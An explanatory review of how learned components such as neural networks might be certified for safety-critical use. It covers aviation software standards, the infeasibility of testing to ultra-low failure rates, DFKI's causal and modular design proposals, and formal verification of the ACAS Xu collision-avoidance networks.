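# Certifying learned components in safety-critical systems: what explanation, causal models and modular design have delivered

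## Why trained components do not fit the way safety-critical systems are certified

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a body it appoints, that a product meets its safety requirements. An airliner cannot carry passengers without one, and trains, medical devices and new car models go through their own checks before they reach the public. Certifiers have examined software for decades, using methods that assume people wrote it, instruction by instruction, to meet requirements set beforehand.

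That assumption does not hold for machine learning. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in a camera image, is a bounded part of a system, and its behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose the network's structure and collect the examples, and an optimisation procedure then sets the weights, the numbers that determine the network's output. Manufacturers want such components because they handle tasks that are too hard for ordinary programming, such as spotting an obstacle on an open railway line. Researchers in several programmes argue that authorities could certify a learned component if people can explain its decisions, if it rests on a causal model of its task, or if it is one part of a system whose parts engineers can check separately.

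### How aviation certifies software

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, describes civil aviation's highly codified certification process. The process starts with the aircraft and gets to the code only later. Engineers list the functions the aircraft must perform and classify the effect of losing each one as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. That severity sets the assurance level, meaning the rigour developers must apply, from E (no effect) to A (catastrophic), though a backup elsewhere in the design can change the level a given part needs. The level does not depend on the technology, so the same network could be at level E in the cabin entertainment system and level A in the flight controls.

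Catastrophic failures are also subject to a numerical limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together, shared among roughly 100 failure conditions that could each kill. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance over a 30-year life of suffering such a failure from just one of its many critical systems.

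According to the same paper, the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults. Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures when some input triggers them. So nobody computes a failure rate for avionics code. Developers instead show that they built it with the rigor its level requires. The standard for this is DO-178C, which has 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification, according to *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a paper by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. The number of objectives falls with each lower level, to none at level E.

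Much of that discipline consists of tracing. Suppose a requirement states that the panels used to reduce lift after touchdown must never deploy in flight. Developers refine it into more detailed requirements, and then into a line of code that deploys the panels only if the wheels are on the ground, the panels are armed and the throttles are at idle. Rapita Systems describes tracing as running in both directions, so every requirement must lead to code and every line of code must lead back to a requirement. An assessor can therefore check what any line is for. A line that traces to no requirement is dead code or, worse, a function nobody asked for.

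Developers then derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise, because code that no requirements-based test reaches probably does something that isn't in the requirements. The most critical software must meet modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it as showing by execution that each condition within a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. The decision above has three conditions, so there are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests suffice: one with all three conditions true, and three that each make a single condition false. With twenty conditions, 21 tests suffice instead of about a million. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report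 a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Where a neural network falls out of the scheme

Networks are used to detect pedestrians largely because nobody can write down, as conditions on pixel values, what makes a patch of an image a pedestrian. The training examples take the place of written requirements. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) conclude that the specification (a precise statement of what a component must and must not do) now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. A data set with too few night scenes is in effect a faulty requirement. A conventional requirements review would not find the fault because, as Delseny and colleagues point out, existing standards do not consider activities such as collecting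 data, labelling it or training a model.

Tracing requirements to the implementation also fails. Developers can trace the code that runs a network, but that code only multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same for a runway detector as for a program that sorts photographs. The weights make the component a runway detector, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Each one plays a small part in a great many outputs, and its value comes from optimisation rather than from anyone's decision.

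Coverage requirements fail in a more misleading way, because developers would meet them with very few tests. A feedforward network, where information flows only from input to output, runs as a loop that visits every neuron for every input, so one test image exercises practically the whole network. The most common kind of neuron makes a single decision, whether its incoming sum is above zero, and a handful of images will produce both outcomes. A few tests therefore achieve full MC/DC on a component that may fail on the next image. Counting patterns of active and inactive neurons would be a more thorough measure, but 300 neurons allow up to 2^300 patterns, a 91-digit number, and even if only a tiny fraction of them can occur, there are too many to test.

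A network can fail even when its developers have followed their plan perfectly. Delseny and colleagues identify three sources of error that remain: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the optimisation may settle on a solution that is not the best available. Car makers had the same difficulty with driver assistance, where a sensor that works as designed can still misread a scene. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, was created for hazards that arise without one.

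Littlewood and Strigini thought the conventional evidence was never as good as it looked. Looking back in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that there was little hard evidence on how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They recalled having summed up the earlier edition of DO-178C as demanding a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying by some other, insufficient method. On that view, a learned component faces a test that ordinary software never passed either. But their analysis also brings out a real difference, because they argue that good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. That is a reasonable hope for a few thousand lines of careful code, but not for a classifier that gets one image in a thousand wrong on its test set, and most classifiers of real scenes do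 worse or not much better.

None of this amounts to a legal ban. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on system safety, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to show compliance and lets applicants propose others, but it is hard to find another that would be persuasive. As of the 2021 white paper, the European railway software standard EN 50128 recognised artificial intelligence for jobs such as fault prediction only at the lowest safety integrity level, and did not recommend it at higher levels. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written to inform the FAA, lists evidence a developer might collect instead, including how well the data cover the requirements and, "where applicable", traceability. The report leaves open how much evidence would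 be enough at each level of criticality, which is what applicants most need to know. Aviation bodies have since begun to address this question in a new standard and draft rules.

### Why testing cannot make up the difference

If a network cannot be certified on the basis of how it was developed, the obvious alternative is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This works for modest reliability targets, but not at the top assurance level, where the permitted failure rate is so low that confirming it would take an impractical amount of testing time.

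Suppose a component runs for *n* hours without failing, failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and the test hours are independent and typical of real use. The chance of seeing no failures is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 / n, or very nearly 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure.

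| Failure rate to be shown (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One unit, running day and night | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

The classic papers reach the same conclusion by other routes. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA and published in 1993, Butler and Finelli took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a tester would wait about ten billion hours on average to see a single failure, which is 1.14 million years with one unit or 114 years with ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after *t* failure-free hours, an observer with no prior opinion should expect only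 an even chance of another *t* hours without a failure. Even a billion failure-free hours would therefore give only an even chance of a billion more.

A failure during the test makes certification harder because the system then has to be fixed. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so confidence has to be rebuilt by running the system for longer. The fix for a neural network is usually retraining, which can change every weight at once, and it is hard to see how much of the earlier test record would still count.

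One shortcut engineers have tried is to extrapolate a program's reliability from the rate at which debugging improves it. Butler and Finelli did this with published data on six programs. For one of them, the model implied that 23 bugs had to be removed, the last of which would take some 340,000 years to appear. Another shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each errs once in a million executions, then at one execution a second the system fails about once in 100 million hours, provided that the errors are independent. If they are not, the probability of failure in an hour could be as high as about one in a hundred. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini give as a reason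 that some inputs are harder than others, and every version tends to fail on them. Two networks trained on the same photographs have even more in common than separately written programs do.

Simulation looks more promising, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini granted that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the test set-up is right and whether it can distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. For a network that processes camera images, another doubt is whether synthetic fog resembles real fog. The 3/n rule cannot settle this because it assumes that test conditions match real ones. A difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift, and testing on the wrong distribution, however long, gives no evidence of how the component will handle that shift.

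Some researchers are less pessimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, since they hold that how much anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the testing budget. ISO 21448 gives a workable example for automatic emergency brakes. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the brake, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres they must drive to demonstrate it. That distance is achievable because human drivers crash fairly often, whereas airliners crash very rarely.

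### Explanation, causal models and contracts

Evidence from the development process is weaker for trained components, and testing is infeasible at the highest safety levels. Researchers have therefore turned to evidence about how the component works internally, or about how little the system's safety depends on it.

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Some explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training, for instance by marking the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Others are built in, because the model is simple enough to read, like a short decision tree. Explanations are meant to give an assessor some reason to trust a network on untested scenes, for example by showing that it reacts to the pedestrian and not to the shadow next to her. Delseny and colleagues include explainability among the properties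 they consider necessary for certification, but add that the full list is not sufficient.

A causal model describes which variables cause changes in which others, so it can be used to predict what would happen if one of them changed, whereas ordinary training yields correlations. For example, open umbrellas predict wet roads well, but taking the umbrellas away would not dry the roads, and the prediction fails on a sunny day at the beach. Causal relations tend to hold when the surroundings change, so people expect components based on them to cope better with distribution shift.

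In modular design with contracts, engineers divide a system into parts and state what each part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. An obstacle detector on a train might guarantee to report any object above a certain size within 800 metres, assuming clear weather and a clean lens. The braking controller assumes it will receive such a report and guarantees to stop the train in time. Engineers can then check each part against its own contract and combine the results, using conventional methods for everything except the network.

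Somebody still has to establish the network's guarantee. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a stated set, can sometimes do it. Where it cannot, designers may add a runtime monitor, which checks a condition during use and triggers a fallback when that condition is broken. If the monitor and the fallback catch the dangerous cases, the network itself may need to meet only a modest target, in the upper rows of the table, where testing is practical. This is the redundancy argument again, and it also assumes independence. If the monitor and the network share a camera with a dirty lens, both are likely to miss the obstacle at the same moment.

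## The German proposal to build trust in through explanation, causality and modularity

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has combined explanation, causal models and modular design in a single programme. It pursues them through CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, a consortium that legally belongs to DFKI. CERTAIN aims to provide guarantees for AI systems and certification of them. In a brochure, *A Center for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, it says it will develop certification and testing procedures, and that guarantees about a system's behaviour belong in the design and not only in a test at the end. (An EU project on regulatory compliance, the subject of *Towards a Framework for Supporting the Ethical and Regulatory Certification of AI* (2025), also calls itself CERTAIN but is a different undertaking.)

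According to DFKI's *ToCertain*, the EU's regional fund and the state of Saarland pay for the project that sets up the centre. Three professors, Kristian Kersting, Philipp Slusallek and Verena Wolf, sit on the advisory board. The executive board includes Kevin Baum, who works on AI ethics, and Patrick Schramowski, who works on safeguards and verification. By 2026 the centre had mostly produced research, along with public events and a training programme on the EU's AI Act. It is still unclear what a finding by CERTAIN would look like. CERTAIN lists trust labels among the things it wants to define, but its brochure says that it does not create labels. A finding based on its procedures would also count as certification only if an authority recognised those procedures.

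### Four pillars

In a short paper, *AI Engineering for Trust by Design*, André Meyer-Vitali (2024), a researcher at the centre, observes that machine learning systems work well near their training data but cannot tell a normal situation from an abnormal one. A robust system has to detect when its assumptions stop holding, and it can't do that if nobody has written them down. He therefore wants engineers to build on explicit knowledge, and he sets out his approach under four headings.

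The first is models and explanations. By a model he means a description of concepts, relationships and rules that always hold within a given context, as opposed to a trained network. Such a model also covers cases outside the training data, so he expects predictable behaviour there. With it, people can see why a system acted as it did, and engineers can simulate situations too dangerous to try out.

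A train's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 100 km/h with a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the train needs about 550 metres to stop, well within the 800-metre range of the obstacle detector imagined earlier. If wet leaves on the rails halve the deceleration, it needs 1,100 metres. The formula still holds, but the system is using the wrong value for the deceleration. Meyer-Vitali argues that a system must detect when it is outside the limits of its competence and adapt, which is much harder than having the formula.

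Causality and grounding come second and get the most space. He argues that explaining a decision means giving its causes. A causal model can also answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions, including cases nobody could observe for practical or ethical reasons. It separates relevant variables from irrelevant ones, so he expects it to avoid the brittleness that comes from accidental correlations. It can also show auditors which part of a design caused an unwanted effect. Grounding means tying a system's symbols to the real things they stand for, and he leaves open whether that requires a body that interacts with the world.

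He argues for modularity and compositionality on familiar engineering grounds. Small components are easier to verify than one large one, and engineers can check the conditions between them, as with contracts. Components reused across many projects also become more reliable and better documented. Making a learned component smaller does not remove the main obstacle to verifying it, though, because a small pedestrian detector lacks a written specification just as a large one does.

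The last pillar is human agency and oversight. A person keeps the overview, the final decision and the responsibility, even after delegating tasks to software, and the expectations between people and software are explicit. Meyer-Vitali's example is a radiologist who works with a system that can explain its reading of a scan. The radiologist has time to disagree with the system, but a driver has no time to correct a car that misreads the road a second before impact. In many of the most critical uses, then, this pillar can't make up for weaknesses in the other three.

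Each of the first three pillars supports certification only if a premise holds, and that premise needs its own evidence. The premises are, in order, that the explicit model fits the situation, that the causal model is right, and that the conditions between components are complete.

The paper argues for the four pillars and cites other work in support, but it contains no experiments. Some of its claims need more support than a general argument provides. Meyer-Vitali writes that causal models can handle data unlike the training data, which is true only if the model represents the causes correctly. Meyer-Vitali's *Multi-Agent Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more detailed but is also a proposal. It sketches a causal model of a city in which weather, values and duties influence how people live and travel, which in turn affects their energy use and comfort. The functions linking the variables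 are still to be learned, and he says the method needs more research and real-world trials.

Other researchers share his view of causality, though they too are mostly arguing for a position. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability are hard to achieve together and that balancing them requires causal reasoning. In a comment in *Nature Computational Science*, summarised by the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2025), Kern and colleagues call causal reasoning a core requirement for automated decisions.

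### Learning combined with written knowledge

Meyer-Vitali proposes hybrid designs, also called neuro-symbolic or neuro-explicit. Part of the system learns from data, and part reasons with knowledge that people have written down, which the system therefore does not have to learn. The written knowledge can guide training and rule out impossible answers while the system runs.

Engineers can combine learning and reasoning components in many ways. Van Bekkum, de Boer, van Harmelen, Meyer-Vitali and ten Teije catalogued such combinations in *Modular design patterns for hybrid learning and reasoning systems* (2021). People call the catalogue a "boxology" because each pattern is a drawing of boxes and arrows. Meyer-Vitali describes it as a step towards engineering methods for trustworthy AI.

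A pattern of this general kind for the train would have four boxes in a row. The first holds the camera image. An arrow leads from it to the second, a trained network that turns the image into a short list of statements such as "person, on the track, 600 metres ahead". The third is a reasoning program that combines this list with written knowledge: the track map, the braking formula and the rule that the train must stop short of a person. The fourth is the brake command. Another arrow runs from the written knowledge back to the network's output, so that the program can reject statements that contradict this knowledge, such as a report of a person twelve metres tall.

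The drawing helps an assessor see where the conventional methods stop working. They cover the reasoning program, which is ordinary software, but not the trained network, whose output every later box depends on. If the network fails to detect the person, the reasoning program receives an empty list and correctly finds no reason to brake.

### Plausible is not the same as correct

Meyer-Vitali writes that the results of AI systems are often probabilistic and that a question may have several right answers, so the goal shifts from guaranteeing correctness "towards verifying for plausibility". This concession matters a great deal for certification, and it is hard to reconcile with his centre's stated goal of trusted AI that is "not just promised but guaranteed".

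A certifier could use a plausibility check as a runtime monitor. The requirements are easy to write (no person taller than 2.5 metres, no object that jumps 200 metres between two frames), and the check is conventional code. Its benefit depends on how many of the network's errors look implausible. If the network is wrong on one image in a thousand, a check that catches 90% of those errors leaves one in ten thousand, and reaching one in a million would take a check that catches 99.9%. The check would not catch the error if the network overlooked a person, because an empty track looks plausible.

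Plausibility would not be enough to accept the network itself at the higher assurance levels, because a plausible output can still break a requirement. Meyer-Vitali also wants trust to come from validated experience, but the testing times calculated in the previous section limit how much experience can be gathered. He notes that a system may perform well outside its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to work. A certifier cannot count this in the system's favour, because the evidence covers only performance inside that domain.

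A causal model can also be plausible but wrong. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a system can test a model that an engineer has drawn. A causal diagram implies that some variables become independent once others are held fixed, and the data can contradict this. Suppose that in the diagram for the train, fog delays braking only by shortening the distance at which the detector reports an obstacle. Among runs with the same reporting distance, fog should then make no difference to when trains stop. If trains still stop later on foggy days, the diagram is missing an arrow, perhaps because fog also makes the rails damp.

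The introduction calls a diagram that passes the test "plausible". It also gives an example of two models that fit the same diagram, although the better action in one is the worse action in the other. A certifier would therefore also want direct evidence for the mechanisms, from physics or experiments.

### What language models know about causes

Meyer-Vitali writes that foundation models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators, "lack any kind of understanding" of facts, time, space, causes and effects because they only assemble tokens according to probability. Meyer-Vitali therefore considers them untrustworthy in critical uses, even when they give reasonable answers "from time to time".

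Work from 2025 makes it hard to maintain that language models have no grasp at all of cause and effect. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey, describes several systems in which language models propose causal graphs, argue over them and revise them, and one such combination improved the accuracy of finding causes in data. In *PillagerBench* (2025), a test of language-model agents in Minecraft, a model reads the description of the game, draws up a graph of which items each action needs and produces, and updates it from what happened in the last episode. The centre's own research has also moved towards language models. The one publication DFKI lists for the project that set up CERTAIN examines how they do arithmetic digit by digit.

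These systems combine the language model with statistical methods, observations or experiments that can correct it, so they don't show how well it reasons about causes on its own. Much of what it contributes may be causal knowledge it has read. The systems also don't address Meyer-Vitali's other objection, that nobody can predict when such a model will fail. That objection is more serious for a certifier, and it would hold even if the models understood causes perfectly. A more promising use may be in design, where a language model drafts a causal diagram and engineers test it before anything runs on a train.

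### Results from MAC-MERLin

The centre's most relevant project is Multi-Level Abstractions and Causal Modeling for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning (MAC-MERLin). Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions. According to CERTAIN's *MAC-MERLin*, the project runs from August 2024 to July 2027 and aims to build expert knowledge into such programs through causal models, so that the programs are easier to interpret and cope better with new environments.

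Researchers around the centre have so far produced mostly tools and theory on causality. Jonas Wahl, one of the project's two contacts, published a paper with Jakob Runge in 2025 on measuring how far apart two causal graphs are, which is needed to judge any method that claims to find the right graph. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, including Kersting, 2025) addresses the problem that trained agents exploit accidental correlations and then fail in slightly changed environments. It proposes COMET, a tool that extracts a causal model.

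How much causal models add is an open question. *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* points out that a learning agent already has the two most powerful sources of causal information, the order of events and the ability to act. It concludes that the benefit of causal reasoning depends on the policy that generated the agent's data. In DFKI's *Causal Models and Representations (CaMoRe)*, Wahl's own group asks when it is impossible to tell cause from correlation and when the algorithm is unreliable.

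The most reliable measurements come from work without a causal model. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, which MAC-MERLin partly funded, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) train neural networks on small planning puzzles, such as moving goods between places, and test them on larger ones. Earlier tests used competition problems with large gaps between sizes, so the success rate at each size was mostly 0% or 100%. Gros and colleagues generate new problems at every size until they know the success rate to a chosen precision. The resulting curve shows where performance starts to fall, which is the kind of evidence an assessor needs to set the limits of an operational design domain.

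In a follow-up, also titled *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) found that a network can fit its training data well and still choose actions badly. They trained networks to estimate the cost of each possible action by imitating an optimal planner. The estimates were accurate for the actions the planner chose, but the networks gave nearly the same value to the actions it rejected, so they chose almost at random. On block-stacking problems, one such network failed once problems reached five objects. After the researchers added a penalty for rating rejected actions too favourably, the same design scaled to 55 objects.

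The best corrected networks solved an average of 59.7% of competition problems with a one-minute limit, compared with 54.9% for LAMA-first, an established planner that uses no learning. LAMA-first was still clearly ahead in two of the seven domains.

Solving six problems in ten is far from enough to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Müller and colleagues also estimate each success rate only to within about ten percentage points with 90% probability, which takes at most about 70 runs. Showing a failure rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a failure.

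But unlike most safety-critical tasks, these puzzles have completely known rules. A program can therefore check every step of a proposed plan, and a plan that passes and reaches the goal is correct however the network produced it. If the network finds no valid plan, a conventional planner can take over. On a real railway line, the check would be only as reliable as the model of the line it uses.

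## A collision-avoidance network for drones: proofs about a part and about the whole

The rules for steering a drone away from another aircraft are nearly as complete as those of the planning puzzles, which is rare among safety-critical tasks. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) gives unmanned aircraft turning advice from a table that its designers computed in advance, so engineers know the intended advice for every situation on the table's grid. Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in far less memory, and those networks have become a standard test case for formal verification.

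### A table too large for the aircraft

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, list seven quantities that describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the last advisory the system issued. The system answers with one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

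The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next situation with known probabilities. For every situation they computed the expected cost of each advisory. In flight, ACAS Xu rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. The grid has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 points, or almost 90 million, and each of the five possible previous advisories has its own table. Each table takes 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a preprint from the German Aerospace Center, say that storing this much data on current certified avionics hardware is a challenge.

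The version that researchers use as a reference replaces the tables with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units and outputs five scores. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 13,305 parameters and takes up 53 KB, so all 45 fit into 2.4 MB, about a two-thousandth of the original size.

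How well the networks copy the original table depends on the measure. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks of this kind performed as well as the table in simulated flights. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed on 92% to 99% of the points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. The two results may be compatible, since a weak left in place of a strong left often does little harm and the system can correct itself at the next step. But an average over all points would have hidden the lower agreement on turns, because most situations need no manoeuvre.

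### Searching for a violation

One property that Boniol and colleagues checked on the tables concerns an intruder that is almost directly behind the drone, between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away, flying nearly parallel to it and no faster. The advisory should then be "clear of conflict". A proof of this property for a network has to cover all such situations, including those between the grid points.

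Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe how most verifiers work. The user specifies a set of allowed inputs and a set of unwanted outputs, and the verifier looks for an allowed input that gives an unwanted output. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every allowed input.

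This is possible because each unit in the networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and outputs max(0, *z*). A ReLU is either active (it passes *z* on) or inactive (it outputs zero), and it is linear in each case. Once the verifier has fixed the case of every unit, the whole network is a linear formula, and finding a violation is a routine calculation. There are far too many combinations of cases to try one by one, so the verifier needs a way to rule out most of them without checking each one.

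A network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs *a* and *b* are the speeds of the two aircraft, scaled between 0 and 1. One unit computes *p* = max(0, *a* − *b*), the other computes *q* = max(0, *b* − *a*), and the output is *p* + *q*, the difference in speed. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.

1. The verifier starts with bounds. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, *p* lies between 0 and 1, and so does *q*. The output is therefore at most 2, which does not settle the question.
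2. It then splits the unit *p* into its two cases. If *p* is active, *a* is at least as large as *b*, so *q* is 0 and the output is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. This case contains no violation.
3. If *p* is inactive, it contributes 0 and the output is *q*, which is also at most 1. No case is left, so the property holds.

Two units have four combinations of cases, but the verifier needed only one split, because fixing *p* also settled *q*. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, the search would have ended at step 2 with the counterexample *a* = 1, *b* = 0.

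The first bound was too loose because it allowed *p* and *q* to reach 1 at the same time, which they cannot do. Better bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. For *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

*p* + *q* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property without any split. The strongest current verifiers combine linear bounds of this sort with case splitting.

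None of this removes the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Elsaleh and colleagues note, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. They save work by reusing results between related searches. When the verifier finds an impossible combination of cases, it records it and skips it in any later search over a subset of the same inputs. In the example, *p* and *q* can never both be positive, even if the allowed range of speeds shrinks. Adding this to Marabou, a widely used verifier, made it up to 1.9 times faster on tasks that included finding which inputs are enough to explain a decision.

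### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, the verifier that made the ACAS Xu networks famous. They wrote ten properties and proved several of them on a subset of the 45 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

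VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run every team's verifier on rented hardware of equal cost. It still includes ACAS Xu, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. In 2026 each query had a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools answered all 186. They proved the property in 139 queries, and in the other 47, about a quarter, they found an input for which the network violates it.

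The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input values | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
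| Road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The VGG-16 queries are narrower than the ACAS Xu queries, so the result does not show that verifiers can now handle networks ten thousand times larger in the same sense. Each VGG-16 query tests whether small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph can change its label, while the ACAS Xu queries cover whole ranges of encounters. The ACAS Xu queries also concern something that matters in flight, whereas anyone verifying a camera-based system first has to work around the lack of a written specification.

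A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. VNN-COMP awards a tool 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 150 for each one found to be wrong, and eight of the thirteen tools lost points this way. One tool had 955 bad results, mainly because of a last-minute bug, and even α,β-CROWN had one. In the benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the queries with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT gave three wrong answers on the ACAS Xu benchmark.

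In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. That would suit certifiers, who could then examine a small checker instead of the large, fast-changing verifier. It would also matter because some teams now write verifiers with AI coding assistants. A team at Stony Brook University used one to build Vibecheck, the tool in second place, in two months, and it had no wrong answers.

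### Correct advice that comes too late

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 100 metres per second each. One carries a network that has been proved to output "strong left" whenever an intruder is head-on and less than one kilometre away. If that drone starts turning at one kilometre, at 3 degrees per second, and the intruder flies straight on, they pass each other about five seconds later. By then the drone has turned 15 degrees and moved about 65 metres to the side. Aviation counts anything under 500 feet (152 metres), at nearly the same height, as a near mid-air collision, so the drones have had one even though the network satisfied its specification for every input.

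The specification was wrong, and verifying the network could not have revealed the error. Whether aircraft stay apart depends on how fast they turn, how long the drone takes to respond, what the intruder does and how accurate the sensors are. It also depends on the sequence of advisories. A network could alternate between "left" and "right", with each advisory acceptable when issued, and the drone would fly nearly straight ahead.

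Boniol and colleagues found that the ten properties from 2017 have a similar weakness. They converted the five tables into an exact form and checked each property at every grid point. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table, and they confirmed these failures in the original tables. So a network that violates one of these properties may be copying its table faithfully. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties define correct behaviour. A certifier would need to know that before accepting a proof about either as evidence.

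### Proofs about the whole system

One way to obtain the right specification is to work back from the system. In the example, the drone must turn for about 7.7 seconds to move 152 metres sideways, and in that time the two aircraft get about 1.5 kilometres closer. If the system updates its advice once a second, they may get another 200 metres closer before it reacts. The network therefore has to output a strong turn, and keep to it, whenever a head-on intruder is within about 1.7 kilometres. Any controller that does this, whether a neural network, a table or a person, avoids the near collision as long as the intruder flies straight.

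Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, put this in general form. They write the complete system as W(S(N)), where the network N is part of the conventional software S, which acts on a physical world W. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, they look for a specification ψ of the network such that

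ψ(N) and, for every function *f*, ψ(*f*) ⇒ Φ(W(S(*f*))).

A network verifier can prove the left-hand part, which involves no physics. The right-hand part involves no network, so people can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof a person constructs. Together the two parts give Φ(W(S(N))). This is a contract in the sense of the first section, with both sides proved mathematically.

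The main alternative is a reachability tool, which starts from a set of possible situations and computes step by step where the system could go next. These tools are automatic, but Daggitt and colleagues report that they rarely get beyond a few hundred time steps. A theorem prover can cover all future time by proving that if the system is safe now, it will still be safe after the next step.

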